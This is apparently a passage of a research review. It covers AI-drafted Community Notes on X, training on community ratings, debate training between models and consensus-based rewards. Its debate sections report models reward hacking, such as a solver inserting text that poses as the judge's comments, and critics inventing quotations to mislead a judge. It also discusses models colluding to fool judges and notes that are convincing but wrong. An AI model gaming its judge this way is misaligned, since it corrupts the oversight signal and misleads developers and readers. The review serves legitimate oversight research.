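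X has added a feature that comes closer to a discussion. Since February 2026, when an experienced contributor requests a note, Grok, the company's language model, drafts a Collaborative Note. Other contributors rate the draft and suggest changes, and the system assesses whether a revision would be a meaningful improvement. In Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes at X, describes the feature as "continuous learning from community feedback". The company has documented how suggestions change the text of a note, but not how, if at all, they change Grok's weights.

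De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. On average the last version scored higher than the first, though some of the gain may be regression to the mean, since the system is more likely to replace badly rated notes than well-rated ones. Criticism of a source made it into the next version 38% of the time, and value judgments only 1%. That is reasonable for fact-checking, but on the city charge it would discard much of what residents and commuters disagree about. Only 1.8% of collaborative notes became publicly visible, compared with 9.0% of human notes and 14.1% of other AI notes. De and colleagues name a lack of ratings as one likely cause, because the median collaborative note had only five raters.

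### A simulated jury that selects notes

*Supernotes* (2024) built most of the reward that RLCF needs, but used it only to choose among finished notes. A language model wrote 100 candidates for each post, drawing on the notes that people had proposed. A second model, trained on 2.1 million ratings, predicted whether each member of a simulated jury would find a candidate helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. It represented each juror by two numbers, the rater intercept and the rater factor. The Community Notes algorithm then turned the predicted ratings into a score for each candidate, and the system kept the candidate with the highest score.

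Participants in an experiment preferred the result to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. The figure was 61.5% against summaries that a language model wrote without the jury's selection. The simulated jury therefore seems to help, but much of the advantage over existing notes probably came from having a language model merge them into one clear text.

As with the Habermas Machine, the predicted verdicts did not change the weights of the model that wrote the drafts. Unlike contributors on X, the participants were recruited for the study and had no stake in the posts.

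### AI writers on the live platform

In September 2025, X began to accept AI writers that outside developers can build and run. The AI writers propose notes on posts that users have flagged, and human contributors rate these notes under the same rules as any others. Li and Bakker ran one such writer from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. In all, 42,521 raters gave 108,169 ratings.

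The note writer was a system of two prompted models. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. Li and Bakker trained neither model on community ratings, but they screened drafts with ClaimOpinion, a small classifier that X had trained on past rating tags and outcomes.

X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes, but the AI notes were at a disadvantage. An AI writer has to wait until enough users have flagged a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. AI notes also had fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes, and regularisation lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker accounted for these differences in two ways.

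Li and Bakker first compared individual ratings, which do not depend on how many other people rated a note. Left-leaning raters found AI notes helpful 80% of the time and human notes 68%. The figures were 90% and 77% for neutral raters, and 73% and 67% for right-leaning raters. The AI advantage shrank towards both extremes. According to the curve they fitted to the ratings, it disappears for raters with a factor near −1 and becomes a disadvantage for those above about +0.55. The note intercept would barely reflect this, since it describes the approval of a rater in the middle.

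Their second method was to keep only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post and rerun the Community Notes algorithm. AI notes then had an average score of 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a real but small lead. Of the direct comparisons by the same rater, 71% were ties, and the AI note won 54% of the rest.

R Street compared all AI notes on the platform with all human notes and reported a much larger lead. The table compares the two analyses. The bottom-row entry for Li and Bakker is calculated from their published rates.

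| | Li and Bakker: AI | Li and Bakker: human | R Street: AI | R Street: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed as helpful | 13.1% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rejected as not helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Displayed, among notes with a verdict | 92% | 81% | 89% | 69% |

The analyses seem to conflict only in the first row, and the choice of posts explains much of the difference. Li and Bakker looked at human notes on posts that users had flagged and an AI writer had judged worth correcting. X displayed these notes twice as often as human notes in general. AI writers work only on flagged posts, so part of the advantage R Street found for them comes from the posts. When AI and human notes were on the same posts, arriving late reduced how often X displayed the AI notes. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, Li and Bakker found that X displayed AI and human notes at almost the same rate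 (27.9% and 27.0%).

In both analyses, raters reject AI notes less often. AI notes also do better in Li and Bakker's data on R Street's preferred measure, the success rate among notes with a verdict, though by a smaller margin. But this is a poor measure of how often notes help readers, because it leaves out notes that never get a verdict, which are the large majority and include those the polarisation filter blocks.

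The AI share of visible notes rose quickly in 2026. AI writers produced 13.9% of them over the seven months R Street studied. Indicator found that eight AI contributors, whom it described as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, wrote 50.3% in the first three weeks of May. By June the company itself was the largest contributor. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the Community Writer, which their team at SpaceXAI runs through several accounts, wrote 52% of the notes displayed that month.

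### Has anyone trained a model on the score?

CN Grok, one of two models that generate notes for the Community Writer, is the closest known model to one trained with RLCF. The other model, Grok 4.20, gets a detailed prompt, while CN Grok gets a short one because the team had already post-trained it to research and write Community Notes. Miller and colleagues say this training used information about what people had previously found helpful. They do not disclose the algorithm or the reward, so CN Grok may have learned from a bridging score, by simply imitating successful notes, or in some other way.

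The Community Writer's results provide little evidence of what this training achieved, because the system also filters posts and notes heavily. On the largest feed of flagged posts, a model that predicts which posts will receive a helpful note passed only 17% of 682,889 posts. The two writers drafted notes for 76,787 posts. Several filters, including a version of Grok trained to predict helpful ratings, then discarded most of the drafts, and the system submitted notes on 8,981 posts. X displayed a note from the system on 946 of those. After publication, another model monitors each note's ratings and can delete a note that seems to be failing after as few as three ratings.

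Miller and colleagues' setup did allow a better test. When both writers produced a note that passed every filter, the system always submitted CN Grok's and, on a random 10% of posts, could also submit Grok 4.20's. Comparing these pairs would show how much the post-training improved the ratings of notes on the same post at the same time. Miller and colleagues do not report this comparison, and it would test CN Grok's training as a whole rather than the RLCF reward in particular.

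The following table separates the systems by what the community's ratings changed.

| System | What the ratings trained | Did the writer's weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| *Supernotes* | A simulated jury that picks the best candidate | No |
| Li and Bakker's writer | An outside classifier that screens drafts | No |
| Grok 4.20 in the Community Writer | Models that choose posts, screen drafts and delete notes | Not as part of this system |
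| CN Grok | The writer itself, plus the same surrounding models | Yes, by an undisclosed method |
| RLCF | A reward model whose expected intercept is the reward | Yes, but only as a proposal |

Ratings can also improve a prompted writer indirectly, through its developer. X lets an AI writer publish up to 50 notes a day if its helpful notes outnumber its rejected ones by 10% of its total notes, and up to 500 a day if the margin is 20%. A developer who wants a higher quota has good reason to rewrite the prompt when notes are rated poorly, and in this way the community slowly selects among prompts.

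Developers have already used feedback from individual platform users in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will give an answer a "Love" reaction. The policy trains on this prediction together with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. A Love reaction shows that one user liked the answer but doesn't account for that user's viewpoint, so an answer that one political camp likes and the other strongly dislikes can still earn a high reward. RLCF would replace this signal with one based on how both camps would respond.

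Outsiders who want to try RLCF face a legal obstacle as well as a technical one. X publishes the ratings and the scoring code, but Miller and colleagues note that it prohibits using its content to train a foundation or frontier model.

### The supply of ratings and of people

Li and colleagues worried from the start that models would write more notes than volunteers could rate, and ratings are now clearly in short supply. In R Street's data, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes still had no verdict, and Columbia Journalism Review counted well over three-quarters of recent notes as unrated. Many of these notes did have some ratings, however. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for display. The rest had enough ratings, but raters hadn't reached the agreement that the algorithm requires.

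R Street projects that 88% of 7,040 under-reviewed AI notes would succeed if people rated them. The projection assumes the under-reviewed notes are as good as the ones that got a verdict. Contributors can skip notes that don't seem worth their time, so the under-reviewed ones may well be worse.

AI writers need fewer ratings per displayed note than human writers. R Street counted 304 ratings for every AI note displayed and 908 for every human one. In June the Community Writer accounted for 52% of displayed notes and 22% of ratings, about a quarter as many ratings per displayed note as everyone else needed. The difference comes partly from deleting weak notes early and choosing promising posts. But raters never see the drafts that the filters reject, so nobody learns whether the filters were wrong, and a reward model trained on later ratings would inherit their mistakes.

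It is less clear whether AI writers drive people away. R Street found that human volume stayed between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew. Miller and colleagues say AI notes add to human ones, noting that 42% of posts with a displayed note had no human proposal, while 30% had none from an AI. They also report that the daily number of displayed notes rose by 86% between the start of September 2025, just before the first AI writer, and September 2026. If the Community Writer's 52% share in June still held in September, all other writers supplied 48% of the September 2026 total, which equals about 89% of the September 2025 total. Displayed human notes would then have fallen by at least a tenth. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different months, but it does not fit the claim that AI notes only add to human ones.

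Human writers were already leaving before AI began writing notes. Indicator's earlier analysis found that 63% of people who wrote their first note in the first half of 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in the second half of 2024. It also found that newcomers whose first note scored just above 0.4, the threshold at which X displays a note, were 5% more likely to write another than those whose note scored just below it. If AI notes receive more of the available ratings, fewer newcomers will get that encouragement.

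Losing raters would harm RLCF more than losing writers. Li and colleagues argue that people's trust in Community Notes depends on who evaluates the notes, not on who drafts them. But the same people often do both jobs, so a volunteer who stops writing may stop rating too. The formula would still produce scores, but the ratings behind them would come from a smaller and probably less varied group.

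### What the score could teach a model

Li and colleagues fear that models will converge on a single "optimally inoffensive" style. In the earlier example, a cautious note that both sides rate at 0.7 has an intercept of 0.2, which beats the 0.1 of a sharper, more informative note that one side rates at 1 and the other at 0.2. But a note that everyone finds only somewhat helpful averages 0.5 and has an intercept of 0, so the score does not reward complete emptiness.

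No direct evidence yet shows that training has made notes bland. R Street found that raters who disliked a note were about 12 percentage points less likely to call it argumentative or biased if an AI had written it. A bridging score should encourage this, and a plain style mostly suits a two-sentence correction. Blandness would do more harm in a chatbot that people ask for advice, criticism or fiction. When one system writes half of the visible notes, its style also becomes the style of the whole programme, even without further training.

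The most common complaint about AI notes was that the post did not need a note. Among ratings that called an AI note unhelpful, 51% gave this reason, compared with 42% for human notes. R Street gives examples of accurate corrections to posts that were obviously jokes. A score for finished notes gives a writer no credit for staying silent, so an RLCF reward would need a separate term for declining to write. The reward could, for example, be zero for no note and negative for a note that raters find unnecessary.

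The worry that Li and colleagues list first is "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong. Current notes appear to be accurate. Miller and colleagues cite an analysis of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that judged 97% of them entirely accurate. But it appeared in 2024, before X admitted AI writers, and nobody had optimised those notes against a model of the raters. Bridging protects against errors that appeal to one side. It offers no protection against an error that both sides believe, and a note that corrects such an error might even score badly with everyone. (Coordinated raters could also push a false note over the threshold.)

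On X, people still rate every note before the public sees it, so a flawed reward model would waste volunteers' time before it misled readers. A general chatbot trained with RLCF would have no such check, because its answers go straight to the user. The people whose ratings are used to train it would also have to catch mistakes that a capable model had learned to hide. Li and colleagues suggest helping raters by having two AI systems debate a note's sources and logic in front of them.

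## Does training on the verdict of a debate between models work?

Researchers first proposed debate between AI systems as a way to train them. In debate training, models argue before a judge, and the judge's verdict sets their rewards. Some researchers also use "debate" for models that discuss a question as colleagues, with no judge. Researchers who propose debate training hope that a judge who cannot assess a difficult answer alone can do so after a capable opposing model has searched it for mistakes. On mathematics problems, debate training has produced more accurate answers than training on the judge's unaided opinion, but only with limits on how much the opponent may write.

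### A game that honesty should win

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described the basic game. Two models answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one model's gain is the other's loss. The models choose their own answers, so both can give the same one and neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, developers need only the opening answer, so users don't have to read a debate.

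Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One model suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which is warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each model has a reason to raise the point that matters most, so the judge doesn't have to hear everything that could be said about both places.

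The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a dishonest answer gives the opponent an easy way to win, and training should favour honesty. Irving and colleagues treat the assumption as something to test by experiment. They worry that judges might believe whatever they want to hear or fail to follow a refutation, and concede that training very capable systems to be convincing sounds dangerous.

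The theoretical argument for debate replaces the human judge with a program that can make only quick checks. If both debaters play perfectly, this judge can settle far more questions by judging a debate than by checking a single answer. (Debate covers the class PSPACE, while checking one answer covers only NP.) Suppose one model's answer is that there are 78,499 prime numbers below one million, one more than the true figure. The judge can't count them all. But the model must also split its total between the two halves of the range, and if the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too. The opponent points to a wrong half, the model splits that half again, and after 20 rounds they disagree only about whether one number is prime, which the judge can check.

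The only experiment in the 2018 paper used two search programs rather than language models. They argued about which digit a hidden image showed by revealing six pixels in total to a weak image classifier. The classifier sided with the honest program on 88.9% of images, but recognised only 59.4% of digits from six random pixels.

### Early training on hidden texts

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate multiple-choice questions about short stories. Two copies of the model each defended an assigned answer. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Training made the model more likely to give speeches that raised the judge's confidence in its assigned answer.

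The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, although the training didn't reward accuracy. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such gain. Rebuttals seem to have contributed little. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, and 75% after reading speeches for both sides written without seeing the other side's arguments. Because the researchers assigned the answers the models argued for, the experiment couldn't show whether debate training improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

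### Solver, critic and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind, on problems similar to those in a demanding American mathematics competition. Each debate has four steps:

1. A solver reads the problem, reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. A critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
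3. A judge reads all of this except the private reasoning and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does so eight times independently.
4. The solver's reward, r, is the share of the eight votes in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − r.

If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both roles under different prompts, so training either role changes the weights of both. For each problem, the system picks one role to train, keeps any earlier text fixed, and samples several versions of that role's turn. The critic therefore learns from comparing several critiques of the same solution.

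The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and its weights never change. It solves 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The policy starts slightly below that but soon overtakes it, so for most of training a weaker model judges a stronger one.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with RLAIF, in which the same judge reads the solution without a critique, and with RLVR, in which a program checks the final answer. For debate and RLAIF, the researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy on problems the policy had not trained on.

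| Method | Source of the solver's reward | Runs | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | Judge reads the solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | Judge reads the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| RLVR | Program checks the final answer | 1 | 77.3% |

RLVR is an approximate ceiling. It beat RLAIF by 4.7 points and debate beat RLAIF by 2.1, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. That percentage is uncertain because the ceiling comes from one run. If the true RLVR peak were 75.9%, the lower bound that Kenton and colleagues report, debate would have recovered about 66%. They also estimate a 99.9% probability that debate peaks higher than RLAIF, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the estimate assumes that several answers to the same problem are independent.

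### Why a stable judge matters more than two points

Finding those peaks required the answer key. Under RLAIF, accuracy peaked early and then fell, while the reward kept rising. Under debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak and stayed there. Without an answer key, developers could not see when accuracy had peaked, so they might easily train an RLAIF policy past its best point. They would not have to guess when to stop if the method held its accuracy, as debate did.

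Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are unrelated to it:

(TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that it rejects. In an invented example, 70 of 100 solutions are correct. Early in training, the judge accepts 60 of the correct solutions and 9 of the wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.55. Later, the solver has learned to sound convincing, and the judge accepts 68 of the correct solutions and 24 of the wrong ones. The average reward has risen from 0.69 to 0.92, but accuracy is still 70% and the coefficient has fallen to 0.29.

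In the RLAIF runs, the coefficient fell steadily. The solver learned to add text that posed as the judge's comments, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In the debate runs, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and the solver did not learn to do this. The decline under RLAIF fits a wider pattern. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models against various frozen judges. The judges accepted more and more answers with little or no gain in accuracy, and the more discerning judges tended to be fooled less.

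Part of debate's advantage may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value for stability, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Both changes would delay reward hacking even if the critiques had no effect, though it is less clear that they explain debate's higher peak. An RLAIF run with the same lower learning rate would show how much of the difference they explain.

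Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better led to faster reward hacking, because the judge's preference often depended on something other than correctness. Requiring the solver to write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline worse than in ordinary RLAIF.

### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

Debate is meant for judges who can't solve the problem themselves. To approximate this, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. RLAIF then degraded fastest. Debate with one critique did better, and debate with a critique and a reply from the solver did best. With the reply, solution accuracy under the weakened judge was almost the same as under the standard judge with only a critique. The reply didn't help the standard judge, because its performance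 was already stable.

More argument can therefore partly make up for a weaker judge, but the arguments were often poor. With the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the solver replied with accusations and emphatic formatting. The judge still focused more on mathematical details when it had also read the solver's reply.

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues prompted the solver to give wrong final answers. It complied at first, so accuracy was low, but with training each method reached about the same peak accuracy as it had without the instruction. Debate again peaked higher than RLAIF and kept the judge more reliable. With the weakened judge, they also told the critic to mislead. Peak accuracy was roughly the same as in ordinary debate, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge's verdicts were less reliable.

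This is probably because solving the problem is an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, though, that a prompt is a mild test. A model whose tendency to deceive came from earlier training might not lose it so easily.

Training also overrode good instructions. The standard prompt told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because agreeing with the solver lowered its reward. Critics prompted to give the strongest evidence against the solution ended up behaving the same way.

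### When the critic misleads the judge

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote much longer responses and won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrain them. They penalized critiques that exceeded a word limit, and limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar results. With a limit, a critic sometimes lacks the space to explain a subtle error, which the judge may then miss.

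In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the critic does not have to be honest, because users see only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts. They still list the critic's reliance on exaggeration among the main limitations of their work. They also warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win. Models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, so training has to begin before any such tendency develops.

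Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment in which solutions became more accurate even as the critic increasingly misled the judge. That experiment used an easier collection of problems, most of which its Qwen3 model could already solve before training. It also limited each response to 768 tokens (words or parts of words), which Kenton and colleagues see as an artificial way to weaken the model. With a small Llama model as the judge, debate produced more accurate solutions than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than RLVR. Meanwhile, the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones.

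Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and tighter limits on critiques. On these problems, the policy could still improve at both solving and criticising. Every debate in the concurrent experiment ended with the critic, whereas Kenton and colleagues' longer debates ended with the solver's reply. The concurrent experiment's main comparison used one random seed, so the experiment is stronger evidence that critics can learn to mislead than of how much debate helps.

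Solutions can improve while verdicts get worse because the solver learns from differences between rewards. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Under a harsher critic, the judge accepts only 40% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The share of correct verdicts drops from 84% to 50%, but a correct solution still earns 0.3 more reward on average than a wrong one, so the solver still benefits from being right. If the critic won every time, all solutions would earn the same reward and the solver would learn nothing from them.

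The critic may find errors more easily than it can convince the judge of them. Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic with the answer key, on solutions from a frozen solver. It learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. A judge whose verdicts are noisy or hard to change would explain this, and would limit what even an honest critic could achieve.

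### When a critique helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied which judges benefit from a critique, without training any model. Their critic was free to agree with the solution. They compared verdicts after a debate with verdicts after the solver alone had defended its answer, using five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming and logic tasks. Debate raised macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers, by 14 to 16 percentage points in three pairings. It made no clear difference in the other two. (One of the gains shrank from 14 points to 7 with a simpler prompt.)

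Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. This rule is plausible but not established, because it rests on only five pairings, all on tasks with checkable answers.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes one debate that succeeded and one that failed. In the first, a program had to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given number. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the program ruled out only sums below n. The critic pointed this out, and the judge tried an example with three nodes and a required sum of 3, where the minimum is 5, then changed its verdict and rejected the program. In the second, a critic correctly noted that a program gave the wrong result when n was 0, but the judge dismissed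 the objection by citing a special case that the program did not contain.

Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting a wrong answer the more important error for training, because rewarding it teaches the policy to produce more like it, while rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward. In the pairings where debate helped, a single critique was enough, since removing all later speeches left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged.

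Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated the effect of training by selecting among finished answers. It sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated how accurate a policy would be if it favoured the solutions that the judge scored highest. On programming problems, when the judge scored solutions without a critique, the selected solutions convinced the judge more often but were correct less often. This did not happen when the judge also saw a critique. Adding a reply from the solver raised accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles, but lowered it on formal proofs.

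In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, selecting the most damaging critiques as well made no measurable difference to accuracy, so the critic may not need training. Preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues suggest that it does, because debate with a frozen critic did no better than RLAIF. The results may conflict because selecting from samples applies less optimisation than a long training run. The best of ten random draws from 50 solutions is the top-scoring one only 18% of the time, whereas training gives the solver many chances to find what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment's main analysis also covered just 28 problems, too few to rule out a small benefit.

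Debates may help human judges more than model judges. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, individual human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Hearing from a single expert who argued for one answer did not help them. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The models started out far more accurate than the people, so they had less room to improve.

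### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the debate about counting primes, the opponent could tell which half of the range was wrong. But sometimes an opponent knows an argument is false and can't find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a number that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but there is no known efficient way to find its factors.

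A dishonest debater claims that a composite number is prime, divides the possible factors into, say, ten ranges, and asserts of each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters can work out that at least one of these assertions is false, but neither can tell which. If only one range contains a factor, the opponent has a one in ten chance of picking it. After three such rounds, the chance that the opponent has picked the range with the factor every time is one in a thousand, so the judge will usually side with the dishonest debater.

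This is called an obfuscated argument. Such arguments arose on their own in earlier debates between people, mostly about counterintuitive physics questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) leaves it to future work on harder questions to test whether these arguments become an obstacle in practice. The mathematics experiments probably don't settle this, because a critic can often find the mistake in a short competition solution.

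Prover-estimator debate addresses this problem by no longer requiring the opponent to find the flaw. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator only has to estimate how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims for the next round and says whether the estimate was too high or too low. If it is right, it earns a reward proportional to the size of the error. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimates.

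In the example, the estimator can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor while remaining certain that one of the ranges contains one. The prover doesn't know which range that is either. Whichever range it picks, the estimate is probably off by only 10 percentage points, or about 1 point if the prover splits that range the same way, so a dishonest prover gains very little.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average gain low without using much more computation than the prover does. An honest prover comes out ahead on average if it can answer all the smaller claims and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ · ε when each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being judged wrongly. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, overturning that majority would take errors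 in a quarter of the positive studies, so ρ is 4. For a proof with ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10.

The protocol rejects arguments that are correct but too delicate. This is the safer error, but it could rule out long arguments in which every step matters. An early version of the main theorem relied on a faulty definition of stability, which the July 2026 revision corrects.

Even with the corrected theorem, training on this protocol could be difficult. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of smaller claims. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is about 0.004, whereas each of the eight votes in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues was worth 0.125. The bound on the estimator's computation also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. With q = 10 this factor is about a billion, so each step can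 be split into only a few parts.

### From two debaters to a deliberating group

A judged debate is a form of collective reasoning, but its incentives are very different from a jury's. A juror who hears a good argument can change sides without penalty, whereas the critic in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues lost reward whenever it conceded, and it learned to stop conceding. Developers who reward members of a discussion group for winning should expect something similar.

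Averaging the judge's eight votes reduces chance variation, but the votes all come from one model and share its blind spots. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote among several human judges as one remedy for bias. When Carro and colleagues tried panels of model judges, neither voting nor deliberation significantly improved group accuracy, even with more judges. In panels of identical models, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. Panels of different models showed the reverse, which is a reason to mix models if a panel will deliberate.

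Mathematics has checkable answers, so Kenton and colleagues could see when reward and accuracy diverged. Nobody could measure this for the question about the city charge. One critic could truthfully object that answer A, which recommends the charge, ignores the cleaners on the early shift, and another that answer B, which only explains the effects, avoids the question. The verdict would depend on which failing the judge minded more. Even if truth is easier to defend than a lie, that wouldn't help the judge choose, because both objections are true. Debate could still expose factual errors in either answer, such as a false claim about traffic in other cities.

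Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached correct, checkable answers to mathematics problems through illogical steps. A critic who points out these steps may be right about the reasoning but still mislead a judge who has to rule only on the final answer. The researchers suggest grading each solution against a list of specific requirements, so that every objection is relevant to the verdict.

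The comparison with RLAIF, and with it the 45% figure, also leaves open how debate would perform against ordinary RLHF.

Two of the findings are still likely to matter for group verdicts. A policy could learn to exploit a model that predicts a jury's votes, just as the solver exploited the frozen judge. And where a critique helps, most of the benefit comes from one specific objection that the judge can check. Developers could combine these lessons by showing simulated jurors a short critique of each answer before they vote. They would have to train the simulation on people who had also read critiques, and they would need a different reward for the critic. On a contested question, a critic rewarded with 1 − r could gain by turning half the jury against an answer that both sides would otherwise have accepted.

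## Can agreement among models, or the structure of an argument, serve as the reward?

Debate training needs a judge, and a policy can learn to exploit that judge's weaknesses. Two other kinds of reward need no judge. A consensus reward favors answers that several samples or agents agree on, while an argument-based reward depends on which claims survive the objections against them. Consensus rewards have made small models considerably better at mathematics, but after long training a model can end up giving the same wrong answer to every question. Researchers have barely tested argument-based rewards on language models.

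### Training on the majority after a discussion

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, present Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), which they developed at Meta. It works as follows:

1. Three copies of a model each solve a problem.
2. Each copy reads the others' solutions and answers again.
3. The most common final answer becomes the consensus, and the system breaks ties at random.
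4. Solutions that reach the consensus count as preferred, and the rest count as rejected.
5. The model trains on this division, without an answer key.

Samanta and colleagues tried several methods for the last step. The simplest imitates the preferred solutions. The GRPO version uses a scalar reward, which is 1 if a new answer matches the stored consensus and 0 otherwise. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares whole solutions in pairs. For a preferred solution y⁺ and a rejected solution y⁻ to the same problem x, it minimises

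−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the change in a solution's log-probability since the start of training as its score. A two-to-one split yields two pairs, and a unanimous group yields none. A related method, KTO, uses the same labels without pairing the solutions. Only the GRPO version generates new answers during training, as reinforcement learning usually does. DPO and KTO learn from a fixed set of solutions.

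The table shows how often one copy of each model, working alone, solved new problems. Each model was trained on 1,500 problems from a benchmark and tested on 500 others. MATH contains competition problems, while GSM8K and MathQA contain word problems.

| Model and benchmark | Before | Imitation | GRPO | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, MATH | 22.9% | 23.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% | 46.0% |
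| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 57.9% | 42.1% | 62.5% | 72.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | 23.0% | 24.8% | 34.4% | 45.1% | 43.9% |
| Phi-4B, MATH | 34.6% | 34.6% | 37.4% | 33.8% | 34.6% |
| Phi-4B, MathQA | 34.9% | 34.0% | 45.5% | 33.9% | 33.9% |

The preference methods usually beat the scalar reward, though not for Phi-4B on MATH and MathQA. Training also made the majority verdict after discussion more accurate. For Llama-8B on MATH, its accuracy rose from 32.8% before training to 59.7% after DPO.

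Some of the improvement comes from models finishing their answers within the token limit. Samanta and colleagues cut off every response at 256 tokens and count unfinished solutions as wrong. In Qwen-2B's discussions of GSM8K problems, training reduced the share of responses without a readable answer from 13.8% to 0.6%. The same model's score on GPQA, a science test it had not trained on, rose from 0.5% to 16.8%, which is still below the 25% that guessing would score in the test's usual four-option format. Samanta and colleagues report that the improvements persist without the token limit, so shorter responses don't explain all of the improvement.

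### What the discussion adds

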